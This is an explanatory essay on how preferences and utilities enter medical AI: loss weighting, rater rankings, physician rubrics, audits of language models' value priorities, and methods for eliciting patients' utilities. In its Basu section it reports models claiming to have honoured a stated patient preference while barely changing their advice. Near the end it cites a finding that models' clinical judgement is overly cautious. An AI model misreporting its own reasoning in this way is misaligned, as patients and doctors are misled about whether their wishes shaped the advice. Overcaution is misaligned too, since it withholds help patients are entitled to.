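Developers train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, by penalising its errors. If they want fewer missed cancers, they can multiply the penalty for errors on cancer cases by some number w. This affects more than the final label. Suppose the penalty is the usual logarithmic one, so that for a patient with a true probability p of disease, a score of s has an expected penalty of

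−w p ln(s) − (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

The score with the lowest expected penalty is

s = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 1, the score is the true probability. With w = 15, the ratio of harms in the Hodgkin's disease example, a patient whose true probability is 0.1 gets a score of 0.625.

A cutoff of 0.5 on this score is equivalent to a cutoff of 0.0625 on the probability, which is Patient A's threshold. Patient B's threshold is 0.167, so a doctor who mistakes the score of 0.625 for a probability will wrongly tell Patient B to start treatment. The doctor can recover the probability from the score only if they know w. Pathfinder kept probabilities and utilities separate, so either could be changed without affecting the other.

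Training a model purely for accuracy also involves preferences. Yu and colleagues cite an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Its developers designed it to match measured kidney function as closely as possible, and doctors use the estimate to decide who qualifies for a transplant. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate for Black patients, with the aim of making it more accurate. Major hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay transplants, among other concerns, and a national task force eventually recommended an equation without it. People can't settle such a dispute by comparing average error, which counts an error that delays a transplant the same as an equally large one that changes nothing.

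Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high reward, comes closer to an explicit utility table. Its reward function gives each state a number for how desirable it is. Yu and colleagues consider this function hard to write for medicine because clinical situations vary widely and patients' utilities differ. A developer who writes one reward function for everybody uses a single set of preferences for many different patients, as Heckerman did with Nathwani's table.

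### Ratings used to tune language models

Language models, programs that generate text, first learn to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing. Developers then tune them using example answers that people write to sample questions. People also rank the program's own answers, and developers use the rankings to train a reward model, which guides further training. About 40 contractors did this work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. According to Yu and colleagues, OpenAI recruited them through crowdsourcing websites and selected them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups.

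A ranking reveals a rater's utilities much less precisely than the pill question does. A rater may prefer an answer because it seems more accurate or because they agree with the approach to risk in it, and the ranking doesn't show which. It also doesn't show how many micromorts the rater would assign to a missed cancer.

Yu and colleagues think decision analysis offers lessons for this kind of training, though they don't expect doctors to start drawing decision trees. One lesson is that different parties' utilities may be impossible to reconcile. Their example is a 14-year-old boy who is short, but not extremely so, and whose growth hormone level is low by American standards but normal in many other countries. Even if he and a specialist agreed on every probability, the specialist might think that little or no extra height doesn't justify two years of daily injections and a risk of rare side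 effects, while the boy might think that even a possible 2 centimetres does.

Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that GPT-4 recommended the hormone in this case when prompted to answer as a specialist, and gave reasons to refuse it when prompted to answer as an insurer. This flexibility would be useful if the prompt included the patient's own preferences. Otherwise, the patient gets whatever default the training produced.

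The same article describes a modern counterpart to Nathwani's role. Isaac Kohane, who heads biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, acted as a "one-person expert panel". He decided which patient should have priority in each of 200 simulated pairs, then compared his decisions with those of three language models. The models agreed with him on simple cases but much less when both patients had urgent needs. One expert's answers can't show whether those disagreements reflect poor medical judgement or a different weighting of the patients' needs.

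### Points in doctors' scoring rubrics

Developers also test their models, sometimes with rubrics, which list things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, involved 262 physicians and gives each item between −10 and +10 points. These points work like utilities, since an item worth 10 counts as much as five items worth 2.

With whole-number points, the most important rubric item can count at most ten times as much as the least important. In the figures used for Pathfinder, missing Hodgkin's disease was 60,000 times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. A rubric can partly make up for its narrow range by devoting several items to one danger, but an answer with a dangerous omission could still regain the lost points through a few minor strengths.

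In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements about whether an answer met a criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases, nearly all of which were judged by only two physicians. Differences in how strict the physicians were overall explained only 2.4 percent of the variance in the judgements. Disagreement was much more common when the question left out information that somebody could have supplied (28 percent) than when medicine had no clear answer (13 percent). The physicians may have filled the gaps with different assumptions, as doctors in the Hodgkin's disease survey seem to have done about whether young women wanted children.

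Those judgements don't show whether physicians would agree on how many points to assign. Two doctors who agree that an answer failed to mention an emergency may still disagree about whether to deduct 5 points or 10.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that rates harm directly, provides better evidence on this. Its 100 cases are based on real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, with three physicians rating each one. On their scale from 1 to 9, ratings of 7, 8 and 9 mean that leaving the action out could cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 indicate mild, moderate and severe harm from taking the action.

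The models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, and most of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent. This comparison is useful because, like Pathfinder's table, it includes the harm of delay as well as the harm of needless treatment.

Wu and colleagues report 95.5 percent agreement on the actions that physicians considered appropriate or inappropriate. But they counted three ratings as agreeing if all were within two points of each other, so a 7, an 8 and a 9 would count as agreement even though one physician expected mild harm and another severe harm. In 84 percent of cases, all three ratings were identical or one differed by a single point, which is more reassuring because the standard is stricter.

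An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, which protects the results from one unusually alarmed doctor but lets one unusually relaxed doctor lower the rating. The physicians were told to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost, which doctors already tend to weigh less than patients do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and come mainly from specialists at academic medical centres.

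Rubrics can influence training as well as testing. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses rubric-based rewards to train health models, then checks the results against physician-written rubrics. Other researchers want to rely less on doctors because doctors' time is scarce. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes juries of language models to rate harms, including psychological and economic ones. That could cover some of what NOHARM left out, but the ratings would then depend on the models' priorities.

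### How models respond to a patient's stated preferences

Basu tested whether patients can change a model's default by saying what they want in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (March 2026). He gave four models a cancer case and a chest discomfort case, each in 13 versions. One version included no preference, and each of the others added a single statement, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The models recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

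| Model | Average rating with no stated preference | Average change when the patient stated one | Changes in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 6 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 5 of 8 |

The last column covers the eight statements that should make treatment more or less aggressive. The other statements concerned, for example, how many options the patient wanted to hear about.

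Every usable response to a stated preference included a statement that the model had taken the preference into account, even when the rating hardly changed, so a doctor can't rely on that statement. Basu says the changes were only 3 to 7 percent of the largest possible change, but his own results show changes of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a scale with a 4-point range, which is 13 to 27 percent.

It is hard to say whether even those changes were too small. In decision theory, a preference should change the treatment only if it moves the patient's threshold past the probability of disease. A patient with a 90 percent chance of a dangerous condition may need the same treatment whether they are cautious or bold. Basu had no independent standard for how much the advice should change, had the models rate their own recommendations, and ran each combination only once. Movement in the wrong direction also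 counted towards the average change. Some ratings moved the wrong way or not at all, which is more worrying than the modest size of the changes.

He also tested six prompt variations on GPT-5.2, using the heart case. Asking the model to score each option against the patient's values in a table, or to state its default position, raised the number of changes in the expected direction from four to five out of eight. None of the improvements was statistically significant.

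### How models' priorities compare with doctors'

Another 2026 study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues), audited language models' priorities and compared them with those of a panel of physicians. The researchers wrote 50 dilemmas with the help of a language model, and physicians reviewed each one. Every dilemma has two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one dilemma, a doctor must choose whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Holding the patient promotes beneficence (doing good) and nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), but violates autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes) and justice (treating people fairly).

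Twelve models answered each dilemma ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each one once. The researchers estimated each participant's priorities from these choices. For each value v, they scored the two options +1 if they promoted it, −1 if they violated it and 0 otherwise, and called the difference Δᵥ. They then found the weights wᵥ that best fitted

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σᵥ wᵥ Δᵥ

where p is how often the participant chose the first option. Finally, they converted the weights into positive shares that add up to 100 percent. The table shows some of the results, including the physicians with the highest and lowest shares for autonomy.

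| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 25 physicians together | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Physician with the highest autonomy share | 81.3% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Physician with the lowest autonomy share | 16.7% | 54.5% | 12.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
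| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

The physicians disagreed a great deal. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. Most models gave the same answer nearly every time they were asked about a dilemma, even when it split the physicians. A patient who asks one model repeatedly will therefore usually miss the range of opinions that several doctors may offer.

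Chandak and colleagues conclude that most of the models fall within the physicians' range, because eight of the twelve were no further from the pooled profile than 95 percent of individual physicians. That measure leaves out the direction of the difference. All twelve models gave autonomy a smaller share than the physicians as a group, and six gave it a smaller share than any single physician. The dilemmas state what the patient or the patient's representative wants, so a low share for autonomy means those wishes had little influence on the model's choices.

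The exact shares are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the values each option promoted, the top value stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, although the ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed much less. The shares also depend on the model version. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July 2026, had an autonomy share of 12 percent, about twice that of GPT-5.2, and its usual recommendation differed in 6 of the 50 dilemmas. OpenAI partly funded the study.

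The audit had no panel of patients, so it can't show whether patients would want more weight on autonomy than the physicians gave it. A utility table doesn't weigh autonomy against other values. If the utilities are the patient's own, following the table already respects what the patient wants.

### "Values In the Model" labels

If developers can't remove such priorities, they could at least disclose them. According to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Kohane and colleagues proposed this in a 2026 paper from the Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare (RAISE) project. Their "Values In the Model" label would accompany an AI tool, much as a nutrition label accompanies food.

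*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains the proposal with a 60-year-old man who has back pain. A hospital that earns money from each scan might use a system that recommends an MRI, while an insurer's system might recommend physical therapy and waiting. Both recommendations are defensible, and neither mentions money. Under the proposal, the developer would disclose any viewpoint it had deliberately built into the system. Independent tests on a library of difficult cases would show whether the system tends towards aggressive or cautious treatment, or puts autonomy above preventing harm. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would help validate the library, and the label would compare the system's choices with those of each group.

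Basu offers his measurements as a prototype for these labels. He found that GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case but 3 in the cancer case, and argues that labels should cover each field of medicine separately. One case per field is little evidence for this. GPT-5.2 and its successor also differed in the other study, which suggests that a label would have to specify the model version and be replaced with each release.

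Pathfinder's developers could have stated the probability of Hodgkin's disease above which their utility table made treatment the better choice, and a patient could have agreed with that number or objected to it. The number would have been more precise than a label such as "tends towards aggressive treatment", which would warn a cautious patient but wouldn't help much with a decision. Developers of systems with built-in cutoffs could state such a number now.

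### What a panel of doctors can and can't fix

Compared with a single expert, a panel reduces the effect of one doctor's slips and unusual preferences, and it shows where doctors disagree. But the size of the whole panel can be misleading, because these benefits depend on how many doctors judged each item. NOHARM, for example, had 29 physicians but only three ratings per action.

More doctors can't remove a difference between doctors and patients in general. Let b be the average difference between doctors' and patients' utilities for some outcome, s the standard deviation of individual doctors' answers, including random error, and d that of the real differences between patients. If a patient gets the average utility from m doctors, the typical error is

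√(b² + s²/m + d²).

For a panel of patients, b is zero. The table uses the earlier figure of 0.15 for both random error and real differences, which makes s about 0.21, and assumes that b is 0.1.

| Size of panel | Typical error with doctors | Typical error with patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 262 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few members. With these figures, five patients would do slightly better than any number of doctors. The result depends on b. For a permanent colostomy, one survey mentioned earlier suggests a difference of about 0.2, which would make doctors an even worse choice. For outcomes that both groups value alike, a panel of doctors would do as well as a panel of patients.

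So a panel largely solves the problem of relying on Nathwani in particular, but not of relying on his profession. Shared instructions can also add to b. If all the physicians on a panel are told to ignore cost, recruiting more of them won't make the panel's judgments account for it.

Physicians supplied the judgements in HealthBench, NOHARM and the audit of models' priorities. Patients have more of a role in the plans for value labels, and patient advocates attended the RAISE conference in September 2025, according to the HMS Center for Bioethics (2025). But in a lecture that December, reported by Mount Sinai, Kohane proposed that the clinicians and researchers who use AI should be responsible for building human values into it. He also warned that one general model will sometimes fail an individual patient.

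Clinicians have to be involved, because most patients can't predict what will happen if a doctor omits a blood test. But a rating of "severe harm" combines that prediction with a judgement of how bad the result would be. Heckerman and Nathwani had the pathologist make the prediction and the patient make the judgement. With NOHARM's scale, the same three physicians make both.

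## Ways of doing without a single expert's utilities

Developers and evaluators who don't want to rely on one expert's preferences can average the utilities of many patients, ask each patient a few well-chosen questions, or report how a program performs for people with different utilities.

### The mean table

Suppose a program sees only the biopsy, so it must give the same diagnosis to every patient with the same findings. If N patients share those findings and patient k has the utility table Uₖ, their average expected utility under diagnosis j is

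(1/N) Σₖ Σᵢ p(i) Uₖ(i,j) = Σᵢ p(i) Ū(i,j)

where Ū(i,j) is the patients' average utility for that cell. The two sides are equal because the order of addition doesn't matter. An evaluator can therefore average the tables first and apply the expected-utility rule once. The diagnosis that comes out best is the one with the highest average expected utility for the group, and no expert's table can lead to a better single rule.

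Heckerman suggests asking what a "typical" patient wants. That could mean the most common kind of patient, a real person with middling preferences, or an imaginary person whose every utility is the average. Only the imaginary person's utilities are sure to give the best single rule.

That person may resemble nobody. Take two patients from an earlier example, a 25-year-old who isn't worried about late effects and a patient with heart failure. Each has a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease and a 0.9 probability of mononucleosis. Suppose a second, riskier operation would settle the diagnosis, and both patients consider it as bad as 15,000 micromorts. Their expected losses in micromorts are:

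| Patient | Treat now | Wait | Operate to find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 25 | 4,500 | 36,800 | 15,000 |
| Heart failure | 45,000 | 8,000 | 15,000 |
| Average of the two | 24,750 | 22,400 | 15,000 |

Both patients should have the operation according to the mean table, although neither would choose it. Operating on both is still the best single rule, because treating both or waiting with both would be much worse for one of them.

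Real preferences can be just as divided. Schneider, Devlin and Brazier (2022), in *Not just another EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK*, analysed 874 people's answers to an online health survey. The worst state it covered combines extreme pain and depression with being unable to walk, wash or carry on usual activities. Its average utility was −0.37, well below that of death, yet 39 percent of the respondents would rather live in that state than die. Extreme answers also affect the mean, and the person with the lowest utility, −9.42, lowered it by about 0.01.

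Each cell of the mean table is averaged separately, so different patients can fill in different parts of it. If doctors could split Pathfinder's losses into the 108 components described earlier, 25 answers for each would total 2,700. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013), a paper from 2000 that went online later, gives a rate of about ten outcomes an hour for interviews about prenatal testing. At that rate, the table would take 270 hours of patients' time, compared with 60 hours of Nathwani's.

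*Health State Utility Values* (Gidwani, Saylor and Russell, 2025) describes a debate over whether average utilities should come from patients or from the whole community. Some critics worry that using the community's answers undervalues benefits to people who are ill, elderly or disabled.

### Two conditions on the mean table

The calculation above uses the same probabilities for every patient, but the mean table can mislead if patients with different preferences also have different probabilities of disease. Suppose half the patients have Patient B's utilities and a 15 percent probability of Hodgkin's disease, while the other half have Patient A's utilities and an 8 percent probability. Both groups rate a missed case at 300,000 micromorts, but B's group rates needless chemotherapy at 60,000 and A's group rates it at 20,000.

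The average for needless chemotherapy is 40,000, which gives a treatment threshold of 11.8 percent. A doctor who knows each patient's probability but uses the average utilities will make the wrong decision for both groups, treating B's and waiting with A's.

| Rule | Expected loss, B's group | Expected loss, A's group | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait with everyone | 45,000 | 24,000 | 34,500 |
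| Each patient's probability, average utilities | 51,000 | 24,000 | 37,500 |
| Each patient's probability and utilities | 45,000 | 18,400 | 31,700 |

*Partial Personalization of Medical Treatment Decisions* warns that tailoring treatment to patients' risks but not their preferences, or the reverse, can make the average result worse than treating everybody alike, as in its main example, antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The remedy in that example is to average the utilities of patients with similar probabilities instead of those of all patients. This requires a database that links people's preferences to their medical findings.

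The other condition is a defensible way to compare one person's utilities with another's. Expected utility theory doesn't supply one, since each person's utilities can be rescaled without changing any of their choices. Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone makes utilities comparable by convention, but it treats a micromort (a one-in-a-million chance of death) as equally bad for a person of 25 and a person of 80.

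The choice of convention can change the advice. In the earlier example, the 25-year-old who wants children would lose 368,000 micromorts from a missed diagnosis and 35,000 from needless chemotherapy, while the 80-year-old would lose 200,000 and 31,000. Averaging these figures gives a threshold of 10.4 percent. The 25-year-old has 50 years of healthy life to lose and the 80-year-old has 8, so measured in years they would lose 18.4 and 1.6 from a missed diagnosis, and 1.75 and 0.25 from needless treatment. Averaging the years gives a threshold of 9.1 percent. If the probability of Hodgkin's disease is 10 percent, both patients should wait under the first convention and start treatment under the second, and medical facts cannot settle which convention to use.

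### The value of individualised care

Even the best single rule leaves some patients worse off than they would be if the doctor knew their preferences. The value of individualised care is the size of that loss, averaged over patients:

V = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ EUₖ(j) − maxⱼ (1/N) Σₖ EUₖ(j).

In the first term, each patient gets the option that is best for them, and in the second, everybody gets the option that is best on average. For the young patient and the patient with heart failure, the average loss is 6,250 micromorts with individual choices and 15,000 with the single rule, so V is 8,750. V can't be negative, and it is zero when one option is best for everybody, however much their utilities differ.

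*Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* (Basu and Meltzer, 2007) estimates V for 65-year-old men with prostate cancer in the United States. Finding the most cost-effective treatment for each man would be worth about $70 million a year, compared with only $0.7 million for finding the treatment that is most cost-effective on average. But nearly all of the $70 million disappears if insurance leads patients to ignore the relative costs of treatments, presumably because some would choose an expensive treatment for a small gain.

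These figures estimate what the information could be worth, excluding the cost of collecting it. Nease and Owens (1994) included that cost in *A Method for Estimating the Cost-Effectiveness of Incorporating Patient Preferences*. Using utilities from 37 patients, they calculated that interviewing each person with mildly raised blood pressure would cost $48,565 per quality-adjusted life year gained. They considered this good value compared with other health measures that doctors actively promote.

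Both kinds of estimate could be too high. Basu and Meltzer point out that doctors already adjust treatment to some patients' wishes, so current practice isn't one rule for everyone. Random error in the answers also makes patients look more different than they are.

### Jimison's method: ask what is worth knowing

An interviewer can capture most of this value without eliciting a patient's whole utility table. *A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models* (Jimison, 2013; paper from 1988) described a program for patients with angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. A typical decision was between bypass surgery and medication.

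Jimison gave each utility a probability distribution instead of a single number. Before the consultation, the distributions describe all patients with chest pain, and their means define the "typical" patient. The program then narrows them with questions. Someone who leads a sedentary life, for example, probably minds occasional angina less than someone with an active job, so a question about daily activity narrows the distribution for living with angina. At every stage, the program recommends the treatment with the highest expected utility under the current means.

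The program ranks its questions by expected value, which is how much an answer should improve the decision on average. Suppose a patient has a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease and is equally likely to have Patient A's utilities or Patient B's. Under the mean table, needless chemotherapy is as bad as 40,000 micromorts. The expected loss is then 36,000 micromorts for treating and 30,000 for waiting, so the doctor should wait if the program asks no questions.

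If a long interview revealed the patient's type, the doctor would treat type A, with a loss of 18,000 micromorts, and wait with type B, with a loss of 30,000. The average is 24,000, so the interview is worth 6,000 micromorts. The answer to a quick question about wanting children might identify the type correctly four times in five. After a "yes", the doctor should still wait. After a "no", the average harm of needless chemotherapy falls to 28,000 micromorts, so treating has an expected loss of 25,200. The average over both answers is 27,600, so the quick question is worth 2,400 micromorts, or 40 percent as much as the interview.

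If the probability of Hodgkin's disease were 3 percent, both types should wait; at 25 percent, both should start treatment. In either case, neither the question nor the interview would have any value for this decision. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* makes the general point that a program can safely ignore utilities when the effort of finding them out outweighs what they would contribute to the decision.

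Jimison also gave each question a cost based on its time and difficulty. Age and sex are in the chart and cost almost nothing, asking how many blocks a patient walks each day costs a little more, and standard gamble questions cost the most. The program suggests stopping when the next question would cost more than it is worth. For the patient who may have Hodgkin's disease, the cost of the questions hardly matters. At the $2.43 per micromort in Howard's base case, 6,000 micromorts are worth over $14,000, far more than the cost of an hour's interview. For a decision about antibiotics, where the wrong choice might do harm equivalent to 5 micromorts, even a short interview could cost more than it is worth.

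The main weakness was that few researchers had collected utilities from large groups of patients, so Jimison proposed taking the initial distributions from an expert. This still relies on a single expert, but the expert has less influence, because each patient's answers correct the expert's description of how much patients vary. If the expert thinks patients vary less than they do, the program will stop asking questions too early.

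### Sorting patients into types

Later researchers at Stanford replaced the expert with a database. In their 1998 paper *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) used the complete answers of 55 women who had valued 22 possible outcomes of prenatal testing. The women could choose either of two tests for Down's syndrome, each of which can cause a miscarriage, or no test. Using one set of utilities for everyone had led doctors to recommend testing to all women over 35.

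The researchers compared women by the harm of swapping their utilities. If a patient's true utilities are u and the program acts on v, the utility loss is

UL(u,v) = EUᵤ(best strategy for u) − EUᵤ(best strategy for v).

Inferential loss measures the harm of using the wrong probabilities with the right utilities, and utility loss measures the harm of using the wrong utilities with the right probabilities. The 24,000 micromorts that Patient B lost by using Patient A's table were a utility loss. Patient A would lose 12,000 by using Patient B's table, so the size of the loss depends on whose utilities are used for whom.

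A computer grouped women who could share a strategy at little loss. Only four of the 18 strategies the model allowed were best for anyone in the database. The researchers then built a tree of yes-or-no questions that assigns each new patient to a group. In some questions she compares two outcomes, and in others she compares an outcome with a gamble at fixed odds. Answering these is easier than naming the exact odds at which she would be indifferent.

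In the two published trees, a teenager had to answer at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five. The first question for teenagers was about having a child with Down's syndrome without having been tested, because the condition is so unlikely at their age that only extreme views change the best strategy. For 45-year-olds, attitudes to miscarriage and abortion mattered more.

The method can work only for patients who resemble people in the database, and 55 women are a small sample. The researchers also assumed that preferences don't depend on age, which let them use every woman's answers for every age group. That assumption would fail badly for a lymph-node table, because the loss from a missed cancer depends heavily on how long the patient has left to live.

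### Choosing each question from the last answer

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, dropped the fixed tree. Their program starts with a distribution of utilities estimated from earlier patients and repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy using the mean of the current distribution.
2. Estimate how much utility the patient would lose, on average, if the questions stopped here.
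3. If the loss is below a chosen limit, stop and recommend the strategy.
4. Otherwise, ask the yes-or-no gamble question with the highest expected value, and update the distribution with the answer.

The program can move to another outcome after one answer, whereas an ordinary standard gamble changes the odds until the patient is indifferent. Its early questions are also easy. The odds in the first question were on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference, so most women would have had a clear preference.

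The researchers tested the program on 51 women, estimating the distribution from four fifths of them and trying it on the rest. The program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with a loose limit and 5.9 to 9.0 with a strict one, depending on age. The most it asked any woman was 16, under both limits.

They describe the loss after two or three questions as very small, but their scale runs from the woman's own death to the best outcome, so the losses can be converted to micromorts. With the loose limit, the loss averaged between 10,000 and 40,000 micromorts and reached 280,000 at worst. With the strict limit, it averaged between 1,000 and 15,000 and reached 87,000 at worst. In Pathfinder's terms these losses are large, so the extra questions seem well worth asking.

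Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, offer a method for cases where nobody has a distribution of patients' utilities. The program chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss and asks questions that reduce that loss. Suppose we know only that a patient rates needless chemotherapy somewhere between 20,000 and 60,000 micromorts. At a 0.1 probability of Hodgkin's disease, treating could be up to 24,000 micromorts worse than waiting, and waiting up to 12,000 worse than treating, so the doctor should wait. This method protects unusual patients, but it gives a very unlikely preference as much influence as a common one.

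### Combining a patient's answer with the average

All these methods have to cope with noise in people's answers. Chajewska and Koller treat an answer as evidence about the patient's utility instead of as the utility itself. If the answer is very unusual, the interviewer can ask again. Otherwise, the program moves it towards what is common among similar patients.

In the earlier example, where random error and real differences between people were equally large, a patient's single answer and the population average were each typically off by 0.15. The best estimate is halfway between them and is typically off by 0.15/√2, or about 0.11. A database of other patients' utilities is therefore useful even when the doctor can ask the patient directly. But the adjustment also pulls estimates for people with truly unusual preferences towards the average. Chajewska and Koller partly address this by letting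 the population contain several types. In their data on prenatal testing, a model with three types fitted better than models with one or two, though they warn that the sample was too small to establish the true structure.

### Asking without gambles

Newer questionnaires save time by asking about the parts of ill health separately. In Schneider and colleagues' survey, respondents placed slight, moderate and severe problems on a scale, weighed five aspects of health against each other, and compared very poor health with death. A computer combined the answers into a utility for each of 3,125 health states. The survey took nine minutes on average.

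To check the results, the researchers also asked people to choose directly between pairs of health states. The calculated utilities predicted 78 percent of these choices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the two states were close in utility, they predicted 68 percent.

Dowie (2026), in *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets*, adapts the survey for use during a consultation. The patient supplies the utilities with the clinician's help, and the clinician then enters the health state they expect each treatment to produce. Heckerman and Nathwani wanted this division of labour. A spreadsheet shows the patient's utilities beside the national average, without presenting the average as the right answer.

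Dowie replaced the survey's hardest comparisons with simple rating scales, which are easier for patients but don't require them to take a risk or give anything up. The five aspects of health also poorly match the decision about Hodgkin's disease, because they cover pain and anxiety but not fertility. The questionnaire would need a new item to distinguish Patient A from Patient B. Dowie presents the tool as a prototype for a clinical trial, which has not yet taken place.

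### Predicting preferences without asking

A program that could predict patients' utilities from their records would save even these few minutes, but the evidence from ordinary personal details is discouraging. In Schneider and colleagues' data, age, sex, children, education, income, religion and experience of illness together explained 8.5 percent of the differences between people. But the model had 48 adjustable parameters, so meaningless details would have explained about 5.5 percent by chance. Correcting for this leaves roughly 3 percent.

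With the figures used above, a prediction from personal details would have to explain half of the real differences between patients to match one answer combined with the average. If half of the measured variation in the survey is noise, those details explain only about 6 percent of the real differences.

Language models could use much richer information. In 2024, a group led by the philosopher Brian Earp proposed training a model on a person's own writing and past decisions to predict what that person would want once they can no longer say. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) describes how such models might combine health records, data from wearable devices and questionnaires about a patient's goals. It also cites a review that found language models' reasoning fragile and their clinical judgement overly cautious.

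A good test would compare the predictions with answers patients gave on two occasions, because no prediction can match a single noisy answer perfectly. It should also report the utility lost by acting on the predictions, since many errors in a utility don't change the decision. Doctors may not catch the errors that do change it. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which 35 to 45 percent of primary care physicians sent patients unedited AI-written messages that contained mistakes. A wrong guess about what a patient wants would be harder to spot than a wrong dose. Prediction makes most sense for patients who can't answer, since they can't provide a better source.

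### Net benefit and decision curves

An evaluator without patients' utilities can still report how useful a program would be to people with different utilities. With only two diseases and two actions, the treatment threshold contains everything about a patient's utilities that affects the choice. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin used this fact to introduce the decision curve, a graph of a program's usefulness at each possible threshold.

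The height of the curve is the net benefit. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating one who doesn't brings a harm H. For someone with threshold t, the ratio H/B equals t/(1 − t). Dividing the total by B and by the number of patients N gives

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of patients with the disease whom the program would treat at that threshold, and FP is the number it would treat needlessly.

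Suppose evaluators test two programs on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have Hodgkin's disease and 900 have mononucleosis. At Patient A's threshold of 6.25 percent, Program 1 would treat 95 patients who have Hodgkin's disease and 300 who don't. One needless treatment counts as a fifteenth of a missed case, so the net benefit is

95/1,000 − (300/1,000) × (1/15) = 0.095 − 0.020 = 0.075.

This is as good as treating 75 patients with Hodgkin's disease in every 1,000 patients and treating nobody needlessly. For Patient A, who rates a missed case at 300,000 micromorts, the benefit over treating nobody is 22,500 micromorts per patient. The other invented results follow.

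| Strategy | Treated at 6.25% (with, without Hodgkin's) | Net benefit | Treated at 16.7% (with, without Hodgkin's) | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program 1 | 95, 300 | 0.075 | 80, 120 | 0.056 |
| Program 2 | 92, 285 | 0.073 | 78, 90 | 0.060 |
| Treat everyone | 100, 900 | 0.040 | 100, 900 | −0.080 |
| Treat nobody | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Program 1 is slightly better for people like Patient A and Program 2 for people like Patient B, so the programs' curves cross somewhere between the two patients' thresholds. Both programs are better than treating everyone or nobody. An evaluation with a single utility table would have reported only one of the columns.

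The curve doesn't show how many patients have each threshold. If nearly every patient's threshold is below 8 percent, Program 2's advantage at 16.7 percent hardly matters. Adding up net benefits across thresholds also brings back the problem of comparing benefits between people, because the unit is each patient's own benefit from treatment. The curve also depends on the test group. If Hodgkin's disease were rarer in that group, needless treatments would make up more of the total.

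### When there are dozens of diseases

With n classes of disease, a utility table has n² entries. Adding the same amount to every entry in a row doesn't affect the choice, and neither does changing the size of the unit, so n² − n − 1 numbers remain. That is one number for two classes (the threshold), five for three classes, and 1,259 for Pathfinder's 36 classes, which is too many to graph with a horizontal axis for each.

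One option is to merge the diseases into two groups, such as benign and malignant. This allows a curve to be drawn but hides every error within a group, as Pathfinder's crude table did. Another option is to split each loss into the harm of delay and the harm of needless treatment. If that works for every pair of diseases, at most 71 numbers matter, which is still too many for a graph.

Varying only the entries behind the largest losses is more practical. Three cases dominated the 1992 study of Pathfinder, so a few sensitivity curves could have covered most of the important entries. Evaluators could also score the programs with many plausible utility tables and report how often each program does better. If the tables come from real patients, this frequency estimates the share of patients whom each program serves best. Tables made up by the evaluators show only whether the ranking is sensitive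 to the utilities.

### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | What it requires | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean table | Utilities from a sample of patients, and a way to compare people | Which single rule is best on average? |
| Brief questions | A few minutes with each patient, and preferably a database of earlier patients | What should this patient do? |
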